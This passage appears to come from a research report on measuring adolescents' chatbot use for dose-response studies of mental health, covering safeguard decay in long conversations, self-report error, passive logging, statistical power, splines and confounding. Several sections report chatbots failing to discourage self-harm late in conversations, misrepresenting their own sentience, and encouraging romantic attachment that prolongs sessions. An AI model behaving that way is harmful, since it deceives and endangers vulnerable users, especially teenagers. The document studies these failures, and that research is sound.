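A language model produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, predicting each token from everything in its context window, the text it can take into account. As Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, the original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation soon dropped out. Some models now have windows of over a million tokens. If Chloe and the chatbot have spent three hours describing her parents as enemies, that conversation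 is part of the input for the next reply, which makes the chatbot more likely to describe them that way again. Her seventh hour is therefore a different exposure from her first.

The model's safety training works against this, but it can weaken. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might respond to a first mention of suicidal intent by giving a hotline number, as it should, yet much later in the same conversation give an answer that violates the safeguards. The statement did not include failure rates or say how many messages it takes for the problem to begin.

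In tests published in 2026, Moore and colleagues took extracts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had suffered delusions and other psychological harm. They asked each model to write the next reply, first from the extract alone and then with earlier messages from the same conversation added before it, keeping the user's latest message the same. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the extract alone and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

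Assuming the failure rate rises steadily between those two points, it averages about 35.5% over the long conversation. Someone who brought up suicidal thoughts at regular intervals would then encounter nearly a fifth more failures than if they had spread the same messages over many short conversations. This difference is meaningful, but much of the risk was present from the start.

Each additional 100 messages raised relationship behaviours by about six percentage points and delusional ones by about four, but had no detectable effect on flattery or on replies that actively facilitated harm. So even within one model, the dose-response curve depends on which behaviour the researcher counts.

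The dose-response curve can slope in opposite directions for different models. Nicholls and colleagues wrote a 116-turn conversation between ChatGPT and Lee, a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, with ChatGPT playing Lee. They gave five models the same test prompts after none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, presumably because a longer history contains more evidence that Lee is unwell. A curve that pooled all five models could therefore be flat.

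A conversation's content seems to matter more than its length. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic ones, and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to tell them apart. The models did worse when the statements appeared later and the clinicians didn't, although eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians after 200 turns. In longer tests of the 12 best models, the decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation and not on length alone.

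In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that concerning behaviour rose over simulated conversations of at most ten turns. However, they had instructed the simulated users to push for a safety failure, so pressure on the chatbot accumulated as the conversations got longer. In a further experiment, they replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies remained less concerning for the next five turns. Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so length can't explain this difference.

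*SAFE-Teen* found similar results with simulated teenagers. In tests without the added instruction, when a teenager pushed back against a refusal, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and 11.8 on mental health diagnosis. These conversations had at most 20 exchanges, which Ben gets through in ten minutes. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with teenagers over hundreds of messages. The logs behind *DelusionEval* probably come mostly from adults, since the few participants who gave their age were between 30 and 55.

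Another problem with using session length as the dose is that the chatbot's behaviour can affect it. In an earlier study of such logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience predicted that it would be over 50% longer. If a declaration of love both upsets a teenager and keeps the conversation going, long sessions will correlate with distress even if the extra hours have no effect. An alternative is to treat the conversation's length as the outcome, as *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) does by recording the turn at which a chatbot first oversteps a boundary in a simulated mental health conversation.

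Any dose-response curve for session length will go out of date as models change. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations, but didn't give the rates before and after. The same update lets ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one conversation to another. This should help a teenager who mentions suicide on Monday and asks an innocent-sounding question on Thursday, but it means researchers can't treat separate conversations as separate doses.

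### Problematic use is a tempting substitute

Given these difficulties, a researcher might measure problematic use instead of the amount of use. Problematic use is marked by loss of control, distress when use stops, or interference with daily life, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. It usually predicts poor mental health better than hours of use do.

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) is the best-known example. The study followed 4,285 American children for four years from about age 10 and grouped them by how their reported addictive use changed between the second year and the fourth. Addictive use of social media or mobile phones increased in nearly a third of them. Children whose addictive use of social media increased had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose use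 stayed low, and those with a high-peaking trajectory had 2.39 times the risk. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with these outcomes.

Michigan Public (2025) reports that by the fourth year nearly 18% of the children had had suicidal thoughts and 5% had shown suicidal behaviour, which includes making plans.

The comparison between screen time and addictive use favours addictive use, because the researchers measured it up to the fourth year but used screen time at age 10. A questionnaire from age 14 has an advantage in predicting how a 14-year-old feels. Many people would conclude from the study that addiction matters and the amount of screen time doesn't, but it shows only that hours at age 10 were a poor predictor. Hours at 13 or 14 might have done better.

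The more basic objection is that the scale may already measure part of the outcome. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth Suicide Risk*, addictive use included feeling distress when not using a device and using it to escape from problems, and only a child who has problems can meet the second criterion.

Dependence scales for AI have the same feature. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, asked 666 Chinese adults six questions about AI companions, covering impaired control, distress, continued use, feeling understood, relying on the AI to regulate emotions, and displacement of offline communication. Cao and colleagues used a single item, "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious", and related it to scores on a depression questionnaire whose items include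 fear. An anxious student will tend to score higher on both, regardless of how AI has affected them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 adolescents, 200 of them depressed, answer a six-item scale with yes or no:

- Four items ask about behaviour, such as failing to cut down. Everyone has a 25% chance of answering yes to each, depressed or not.
- Two items ask about distress without the chatbot and relying on it to stay calm. Depressed adolescents have a 60% chance of answering yes to each, and the others 20%, because depression makes most frustrations harder to bear.

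If answering yes to three or more items counts as problematic use, and the answers are otherwise independent, about 76 of the depressed adolescents and 115 of the others will qualify. Of the problematic users, 40% will be depressed, compared with 15% of everyone else, a risk ratio of 2.6. This ratio appears even though the behaviour items in this example are unrelated to depression and the chatbot has harmed nobody.

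Overlap doesn't necessarily explain all of Xiao and colleagues' result. Suicidal behaviour is very different from being upset about a missing phone, and a child who can't stop using something has a problem even if it never leads to another. Nagata and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask adolescents about dependence and motives as well as frequency. This makes sense in a clinic, because a paediatrician needs to find the teenagers who are in trouble, whichever way the causation runs.

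Dose-response researchers need to know whether chatbot use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to more use, and a problematic-use scale is a bad measure of dose for answering that. In one study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues review, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Problematic use works better as an outcome. Researchers can then test whether adolescents who have more personal conversations, or use a more flattering chatbot, become more dependent later. If they use the scale to predict depression, they should at least report the behaviour items separately from the distress items.

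### Time limits already in law

Legislators have had to choose a unit too, mostly settling on unbroken time. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law also uses three hours, but it requires only a reminder that the user isn't talking to a human, and it applies to all ages. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

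None of these texts cites a dose-response curve for its number, and there was no established curve for adolescents' chatbot sessions. Companies have no better basis. OpenAI introduced break reminders during long sessions in August 2025 and promised to keep adjusting them so that they "feel natural and helpful", a criterion based on how users like the reminders rather than when harm begins.

If the Californian rule covered all three invented adolescents, Chloe would get reminders at 11 pm and 2 am, but Ana and Ben would never get one. The rule's timer restarts each evening, even though Ben continues the same conversation. He and his chatbot exchange about 240 messages an hour, so on his second night he passes the 350 additional messages at which Moore and colleagues found more failures.

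A reminder is easy to add and may get some teenagers to bed, so the lack of a dose-response curve isn't a reason to scrap it. But parents may mistake three hours for a safe dose. A break also leaves the earlier text in the context window when the teenager comes back. To address that, a rule would have to act on the model. When Kalinich and colleagues restated the models' instructions late in a therapy transcript, the typical model recovered 89% of the accuracy it had lost, but only 38% when the earlier conversation was adversarial.

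## Measuring use and fitting a curve to it

Most screen-time researchers have measured dose by asking people how much they use their devices. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use, covering about 52,000 participants. The average correlation was only 0.38. In a related set of 49 comparisons, the average self-report was within 5% of the average log in three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Scores on problematic-use questionnaires correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. Only two of the 66 comparisons came from adolescents.

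### What a correlation of 0.38 does to a slope

Suppose each extra hour of daily chatbot use raises an adolescent's depression score by b points. Let T be the true hours, R the reported hours and e the error, so that R = T + e. The error is purely random if it averages zero and is unrelated to true use, mood or anything else in the study.

A researcher who has only R estimates the slope by dividing the covariance of R and the depression score by the variance of R. Random error adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance, so the estimate comes out too small:

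estimated slope = b × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* calls the fraction the attenuation factor. Under random error, it equals the square of the correlation between R and T. Parry and colleagues' result of 0.38 therefore gives an attenuation factor of 0.38² = 0.144, so the estimated slope is about 14% of the true one. If an extra hour really added 2 points to the score, the study would find an increase of about 0.3 points.

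Standardised effects shrink less, to 38% of their true size, because random error also increases the SD of reported use. The share of variation explained shrinks to 14% of its true value. If all the error in Orben and Przybylski's surveys were random and of this size, the 0.4% they reported would correspond to a true share of about 2.8%.

However, the error is almost certainly not purely random. If it were, the standard deviation (SD) of reported hours would be 2.6 times that of logged hours (1/0.38). Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, logged the Android phones of 495 American adolescents, aged about 14, for three weeks. Logged social media use had an SD of 1.93 hours a day, and the adolescents' own estimates for the past year had an SD of 1.97. The two SDs can only be this close if heavy users tend to report too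 little relative to light users.

A more general formula covers this case, as long as the error is still unrelated to mood:

estimated slope = b × r × SD(T) / SD(R)

Here r is the correlation between true and reported use. In Zhao and colleagues' data r was 0.50, so the slope would shrink to 49% of its true size, whereas squaring the correlation would give 25%. The 14% figure is therefore a warning about how far a slope can shrink, and multiplying a published slope by seven is not a valid correction.

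### When the error depends on mood

Random error in reported use can hide an effect but doesn't create one, while error that depends on mood can do both. In this invented example, 1,000 adolescents use a chatbot for either 10 or 30 minutes a day, and depression is unrelated to use. Everyone reports their use accurately except half of the depressed 10-minute users, who report 30 minutes.

| | Truly 10 minutes | Truly 30 minutes | Say 10 minutes | Say 30 minutes |
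|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Depressed | 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Share depressed | 20% | 20% | 11% | 27% |

The reported figures give an odds ratio of 3 for the heavier users, although the true odds ratio is 1. If half of the depressed 30-minute users reported 10 minutes instead, perhaps out of embarrassment, the odds ratio would be one third and chatbot use would appear to protect against depression.

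There is decent evidence that this happens with phones. *The role of depression in the discrepancy* (2021) compared 325 iPhone users' estimates of their phone use with Apple's Screen Time records. Depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with logged use, and more strongly with overestimating than with underestimating. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in adolescents. Those whose parents described them as more withdrawn, anxious or depressed reported slightly more social media use, but their phones did not log significantly more. The associations with self-reports were tiny (0.05 to 0.06 SD), so chance could explain the difference between the two measures.

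*Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes that studies using logs typically find low or nonexistent correlations with well-being. If self-reports contained only random error, studies using logs should find stronger associations than those using self-reports. At least some of the association between screen time and low mood in questionnaire studies may therefore come from how unhappy people estimate their use.

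The direction of the bias is unknown for chatbots. A depressed teenager might overestimate their use, as phone users seem to, or underreport it to avoid admitting to two hours a night with a virtual girlfriend. Errors in the other variables also matter. If a study measures loneliness badly, adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding, and the estimated effect of use can be wrong in either direction, as *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns.

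More specific questions would make self-reports somewhat more accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.18 for total screen time over the past year but 0.64 for social media over the past three weeks, so researchers should ask about specific apps and recent weeks. The correlation for games was only 0.08, probably because only a third of the adolescents' gaming took place on phones and the logs missed the rest. Phone logs could easily miss chatbot use too, because many teenagers use chatbots on laptops.

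### What passive logging shows about adolescents

Passive logging records use automatically instead of asking people about it. The main study to do this for young people's AI use is *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, February 2026). It used data from Aura, an app that parents buy to monitor their children's devices. The sample was 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17, with an average of 141 days of data each between September 2024 and April 2025.

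About a third of the children (2,072) had used an AI app, including half of those aged 15 to 17. The users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds, which adds up to about 25 minutes over 141 days. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day. Users aged 15 to 17 had a similar mean (2.33 minutes) and a slightly higher median (0.28). AI apps took up 0.4% of all smartphone time, and the children spent about a minute and a half on AI for every 100 minutes on social apps.

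Most users (79%) had used ChatGPT, but seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users were companion chatbots. The most used of these were PolyBuzz, with 172 users, and Character.AI, with 128. One child in eight had used an AI app between 10 pm and 4 am.

According to the abstract, the heaviest users spent over 40 minutes a day on AI. This figure seems to come from adding three standard deviations to the mean for weekend days, and it doesn't show how many children used AI that much. The data look nothing like a bell curve, so we can't assume that about one child in 700 was above that level, as we could if they did.

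All of these figures are probably too low. Aura measured use mainly through an on-screen keyboard that families could choose to switch on. The researchers added network traffic data only for ChatGPT. The keyboard registers typing, so if a girl spends five minutes reading a long reply from her companion chatbot, that time isn't counted. The method also missed voice conversations, chatbots opened in a browser, and those built into apps such as Snapchat. The families had chosen to pay for monitoring, and the children presumably knew or suspected that somebody was watching. Maheux and colleagues call their estimates conservative.

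The data also end in April 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology. The Common Sense Media survey published 18 months later found about an hour of use among children who had used AI the day before. This is partly consistent with the logs, because a teenager who uses a chatbot for an hour on one day in 30 averages two minutes a day. Some of the remaining gap must be growth in use, some is use that Aura missed, and some may be exaggeration. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without logs and questionnaires from the same children.

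### What they type

A second study of Aura users, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, July 2026), analysed keystrokes recorded from 3,363 young people between January and September 2025. The researchers grouped everything one child typed into one app on one day into an "app-day", which gave 42,355 app-days. A language model labelled the themes in each, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders.

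| Theme | Share of app-days | Share of users, at least once | App-days per such user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows why the choice of unit matters. Sexual role-play was five times as common as support for sadness or anxiety when measured in app-days, but only about 1.3 times as common when measured in users, because users who tried role-play came back far more often. App-days with violence or sexual role-play also contained the most words. A cohort study that used total messages as its dose would therefore largely measure role-play, even though most of the children used AI mainly as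 a tool.

Sexual role-play appeared in 11% to 19% of app-days among children under 12, depending on the age group, and was less common at 16 and 17. These rates would be alarming if they held for children in general, but parents may be more likely to monitor a young child who already worries them. Some of the ages are also wrong, since eight participants were recorded as one year old. Perhaps a parent or an older sibling was using the device.

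The keyboard captured only the children's side of the conversation, so the study can't measure how flattering or romantic the chatbots were. When the keyboard recorded no keystrokes, the researchers couldn't tell whether the child hadn't used AI or had switched to another keyboard. Maheux and colleagues suspect that children switched off the study's keyboard for their more explicit or risky conversations. If distressed teenagers do this more than others, logs too have errors that depend on mood.

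### Where to get better records

Researchers can get logged data from the device, from the user's chatbot account, or from the company that runs the chatbot.

| | Device logs | Account exports | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cover many apps, but often miss browsers, voice and other devices | Contain every saved message and reply, but from one account only | Contain every user's messages, but only for that company's products |
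| Privacy | App names and times reveal fairly little, typed text a great deal | Researchers receive whole conversations, including what they say about other people | The company already has the conversations and can share only totals |
| Access | Phone makers restrict it, and parents usually have to agree | Users can request their own data | The company decides |

Apple's restrictions have seriously hindered device logging. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 1,483 adolescents agreed to install the logging app, but only the 495 with Android phones produced data. They came from poorer families on average and were more often boys. Aura gets around the restriction with its keyboard, and nearly all the participants in the July study had Apple devices. But the keyboard is much more intrusive than a timer. *Technology Effects and Child Health*, the protocol for a new study with the same app, lists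 keystrokes, contacts, viewing history and search history among the data it collects. For the February study, an ethics board waived the consent requirement for parents and children because the data were anonymous and parents had accepted Aura's general terms.

Account exports are the best source for the measures in the previous section, such as personal conversation and the chatbot's behaviour. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 300 adults, who requested their data under European data protection law, although half of them lived in the United States. Participants received $5 for their conversations and donated 825,000 exchanges in total.

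Timestamps need careful handling even in complete exports. Karnam and colleagues report that conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average but contained an average of six exchanges. People were obviously coming back to old conversations days or weeks later, like Ben in the previous section. A researcher who treated the first and last timestamps as the start and end of a session would wrongly conclude that ordinary users talk to ChatGPT for many hours at a time. Splitting conversations wherever there is a long gap corrects most of this error.

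Data from a single account may miss a substantial amount of a person's use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that 76.5% of the adults who had donated ChatGPT histories used another AI service more than once a month.

Donors can also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users donated their chat logs. Donors tended to have lower well-being and to disclose more about themselves, so the sample was selected partly on the outcome. The paper is inconsistent about whether heavy users were more likely to donate, since its text says they were and a table caption says the opposite. There is a precedent for asking minors to donate data. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* (Yap, Skeggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial of social media data donation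 with 358 participants aged 13 to 18.

Company records avoid most of the selection bias. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI linked users' survey answers to their accounts and used automated classifiers to label the emotional content of their conversations. This is the cheapest way to study very large numbers of people, and it can protect privacy fairly well. But outsiders can't check the results without the company's cooperation, and the company has an interest in what they show.

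A good cohort study would probably combine these sources. It could ask everyone about their use, log the phones of a random subsample, and collect exports from those willing to share them. The subsample would supply the correlation and standard deviations needed to correct the slope, and would show whether depressed adolescents make different errors when reporting their use.

### One child with an eighth of the weight

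Even with accurate records, fitting the curve would be a problem because most of the adolescents would be clustered at one end. In a straight-line regression, a person's influence on the slope is proportional to the square of their distance from the average dose. Among the 2,072 AI users in the February study, the child who averaged 172.5 minutes a day would have about an eighth of the total influence.

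Maheux and colleagues didn't measure mental health. If they had, and this child's depression score had been 2 SDs above average for some unrelated reason, that score alone would have added 0.09 SD per hour of use to the slope. A newspaper could then report a harmful effect of chatbots based on one 13-year-old's score.

Taking the logarithm of minutes reduces the influence of extreme users, but it assumes that going from one minute to two has the same effect as going from one hour to two. That is hard to believe if the harm comes from lost sleep. Adding a squared term gives extreme users even more influence, so they can change the shape of the curve for everyone else.

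### Finding enough heavy users

If heavy users are what worries people, the simplest analysis is to compare them with everyone else. The smallest difference that such a study can reliably detect, in SDs, is:

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of heavy users and others. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, from the requirement of 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

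Suppose that 1% of adolescents are heavy users. A cohort of 10,000, which would be large and expensive, then contains only 100 of them, and the smallest detectable difference between them and the rest is 2.8 × √(1/100 + 1/9,900) = 0.28 SD. In Przybylski and Weinstein's English data, seven hours of weekday smartphone use was associated with a well-being score only 0.14 SD lower, a difference this cohort would probably be too small to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a high depression score, if the risk is 10% among the other adolescents, it would have to be roughly twice that among heavy users for the study to detect the difference reliably.

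The remaining 9,900 participants are of little help, because the 1/100 dominates the formula. To detect a difference of 0.10 SD, a random sample needs about 80,000 people. Oversampling, which means deliberately recruiting more heavy users than their share of the population, is much more efficient:

| Design | Screened | Heavy users followed | Others followed | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
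| Random sample | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 0.28 SD |
| Larger random sample | 80,000 | 800 | 79,200 | 0.10 SD |
| Oversampling | 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.10 SD |

Oversampling reduces how many adolescents a study must follow, but not how many it must screen to find the heavy users. Screening 100,000 adolescents seems feasible, since the Australian school survey covered about that many. A few questions could identify likely heavy users, and logs could then confirm who they are. Confirmation matters because if half of the supposed heavy users are misclassified, the difference between the groups halves, and the study needs four times as many people.

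Recruitment must depend only on how much adolescents use chatbots. An advertisement asking for teenagers who are worried about how much they talk to AI would attract unhappy heavy users and miss the contented ones. Researchers also need to weight the data when they estimate averages for all adolescents. In the oversampled design, heavy users make up 20% of the participants instead of 1%, so each heavy user should count as 0.05 of a person and every other participant as about 1.24.

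### Separating any use from the amount of use

Two-thirds of the children in the February study had no recorded AI use. If non-users differ from users for other reasons, fitting a single line to all the children can make that difference look like an effect of the amount of AI use.

Suppose that 680 adolescents who don't use a chatbot have an average depression score of 5. Another 160 use one for 2 minutes a day and 160 for 20 minutes a day, and both groups average 6. Average scores are the same for both groups of users, but a straight line fitted to all 1,000 adolescents rises by nearly 0.05 points per minute. Extending that line would lead to a prediction that an hour of daily use adds 2.7 points.

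The solution is to include both any use and the amount in the model:

D = b₀ + b₁A + b₂m

D is the depression score, m is minutes of use, and A is 1 for users and 0 for non-users. The coefficient b₁ is the gap between non-users and the lightest users, and b₂ is the change per extra minute among users. In the example, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0, which is correct. These estimates are also more useful to a parent whose child already uses ChatGPT for homework and wants to use it more.

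The curve among users may still bend. A spline allows for this by joining separate pieces at chosen points, called knots. The simplest kind consists of straight lines. With one knot at 30 minutes, the equation is:

D = b₀ + b₁A + b₂m + b₃(m − 30)₊

The last bracket is zero up to 30 minutes and equals the number of minutes above 30 after that. The slope is therefore b₂ below the knot and b₂ + b₃ above it. If only long use is harmful, b₂ will be near zero and b₃ positive. Smoother versions use curved pieces, usually with straight ends so that a few extreme users have less effect on the curve there. With a spline, unlike a parabola, the shape at low doses doesn't determine the shape at high doses.

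For chatbot use, researchers should put the knots at meaningful daily durations, such as 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and choose them before seeing the outcomes. The usual advice is to put knots at percentiles of use so that each piece has plenty of data, but this works badly when most use is very brief. In the February data, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles among users were about 2, 11 and 50 seconds a day. A linear spline with those knots could bend three times in the first minute and would then be a single straight line from 50 seconds to nearly three hours. Researchers should also oversample heavier users so that there are enough people above each knot, and print the number of participants along the bottom of the graph so that readers can see where the curve depends on only a few teenagers.

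Choosing a different curve cannot correct errors in how use was measured. If harm begins at an hour a day, self-reports will place some half-hour users above that threshold and some two-hour users below it, so a sharp bend in the true curve will look like a gentle slope in the data.

### A survey of adults that seems to show a gradient

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026) is the largest study so far of how depression varies with the frequency of AI use. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025. Participants chose one of seven frequencies of AI use, from never to several times a day, and filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The average score was 6.4 (SD 6.7).

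After adjustment for age, income and other background variables, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it (0.16 SD; 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.13 SD; 0.35 to 1.37). Confounding could account for both differences entirely. Even if it doesn't, the estimates don't form a rising curve, because the estimate is lower for people who used AI several times a day than for those who used it once.

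The data also don't establish that symptoms fall with very frequent use. The difference between the two groups is −0.22 points, with a confidence interval from about −1.0 to 0.5, assuming the two estimates are independent. This is compatible with a further rise, a fall, or a plateau.

The abstract nevertheless says that "Greater levels of AI use were associated with modest increases in depressive symptoms". A reader would naturally take this to mean that symptoms increase with each step up in use. The other headline figure, 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, compares everyone who used AI daily or more with everyone else, so it can't show a gradient. A significant trend across the seven categories wouldn't show that symptoms increase at each step either, because a jump between "never" and "once or twice" followed by a flat line could also produce a significant trend. To claim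 that the curve keeps rising, researchers need to show that it rises between the higher categories.

Measures of frequency may also miss a real gradient because they lump different purposes together. Perlis and colleagues found that personal use was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms (0.31 points), whereas use for work or school was not. Cao and colleagues found no association with overall frequency among Chinese university students, but those who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer depressive symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more.

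The survey provides very little evidence about adolescents. According to its summary, the association was found "particularly among younger users", but it was strongest at ages 45 to 64 and wasn't significant at 18 to 24, the group closest in age to adolescents. The lack of a significant result at 18 to 24 doesn't show that younger people are safe, because only 214 of the 1,855 participants in that group used AI daily. By the formula above, the smallest difference the survey could reliably detect in this group was about 0.20 SD, or 1.4 points, which is more than the 1.08 points found in the whole sample.

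## Confounders that carry over and confounders that are new

Confounding could explain why daily AI users had higher depression scores in the survey by Perlis and colleagues. Screen researchers have had the same problem for years, so they know most of the likely confounders. Those confounders also apply to chatbot use, but several others are new or much stronger with chatbots.

### The usual list

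| Confounder | How screen researchers handle it | What changes with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier depression | Measure symptoms first and adjust for them | Probably stronger, because some adolescents ask chatbots for help with it |
| Family conflict | Adjust for closeness to parents, though heavy use can also cause conflict | A chatbot can stand in for a parent who won't listen |
| Income | Adjust for income, or for parents' education and occupation | May work in the opposite direction |
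| Sleep | Adjust for it, or treat it as a result of use | Much the same |
| Loneliness | Adjust for it where the survey asked | Probably stronger, because companion chatbots offer company |
| Inherited traits | Use twins or genetic scores | Unknown |

Ordinary background variables can explain a good part of an association. Xu, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring genetic confounding of the associations between screen time and depressive symptoms*, used data on 3,003 people born in the west of England in the early 1990s. Each extra SD of daily screen time at 16 was associated with 0.11 SD more depressive symptoms at 26. Adjusting for sex, family background and whether the participant was out of both school and work at 16 cut this to 0.06 SD. The researchers had measured depressive symptoms at 16 but didn't adjust for them, so some of the remaining association may reflect depression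 that participants already had at 16.

Adjustment can also strengthen an association. For weekday gaming at age 26, it raised the association from 0.04 to 0.13, presumably because men play more and report fewer symptoms. Adjusting for income could have a similar effect for chatbots. Heavy screen use tends to be more common in poorer families, but in Perlis and colleagues' survey, adults with household incomes of $100,000 or more had nearly twice the odds of using AI daily as those with incomes below $25,000. Richer people are usually less depressed, so a study that ignored income could make AI look safer than it is. The pattern may differ among adolescents.

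Inherited traits are harder to adjust for. *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding underlying the association between media use* gives the example of impulsiveness, which could lead a child both to use more social media and to have attention problems. Researchers can add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score for depression, but the score captures only a little of the inherited risk. In the English data, adjusting for it left the association at 0.06. Xu and colleagues then estimated that a score capturing more of the inherited risk would have reduced the association to 0.04.

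Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Genetic Risk in the Association of Screen Time With Psychiatric Problems*, applied the same method to 4,262 American children aged 9 to 11. Using polygenic scores alone, they estimated that genes explained 10% of the association between screen time and emotional problems. The figure rose to 43% with a heritability estimate from measured DNA and to 100% with one from twins. The scores are too crude and twin estimates can be too high, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 100%.

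### Using a chatbot because something is wrong

Confounding by indication occurs when people use something because they are already unwell, which makes it look harmful. For example, people who take antidepressants are more depressed than people who don't, but this doesn't show that the pills cause depression. Screen research has a mild version of this problem, since unhappy teenagers may watch videos to escape a bad mood. The problem is probably worse in chatbot research, because a teenager can ask a chatbot directly what to do about a panic attack.

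McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for RAND, a research organisation, and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The share among adolescents alone must be lower, because the odds of such use were 3.65 times as high among 18- to 21-year-olds as among 12- to 14-year-olds. The odds were also 1.89 times as high among respondents who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months as among those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

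If we assume that a fifth of all these young people had spoken to a physician, the odds ratio implies a rate of about 29% among those who asked chatbots for advice and 18% among the rest. The two groups therefore probably differed in illness before any chatbot was involved, which would confound a comparison of their depression scores. Speaking to a physician is an imperfect sign of illness, though, because it also depends on being willing to ask for help and able to get it.

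McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, put the share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice at 13.1% in early 2025. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a rise of more than 40% since then. But 65.5% of the earlier users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% of the later ones. Multiplying the shares gives 8.6% of all young people in the earlier survey and 8.2% in the later one, so the growth was in occasional use, not in use at least monthly. Some of that growth may reflect a change in wording, since the earlier question asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous and the later one added stress. A group of "light users" recruited in one year may therefore be quite different from one recruited the next.

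Poor access to care also pushes adolescents towards chatbots. According to McBain and colleagues, 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Those who turned to AI during mental health struggles reported more barriers to professional care, including cost, lack of caregiver support, and not knowing that help existed.

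This creates a problem that adjusting for earlier depression can't solve. Imagine two girls who are equally depressed in September. One sees a therapist, and the other, whose parents can't afford one, talks to ChatGPT. By June the first girl has recovered and the second hasn't. ChatGPT will look harmful even if it did nothing, because the study has measured the benefit of therapy. Researchers need to ask about treatment that adolescents received and treatment they wanted but couldn't get.

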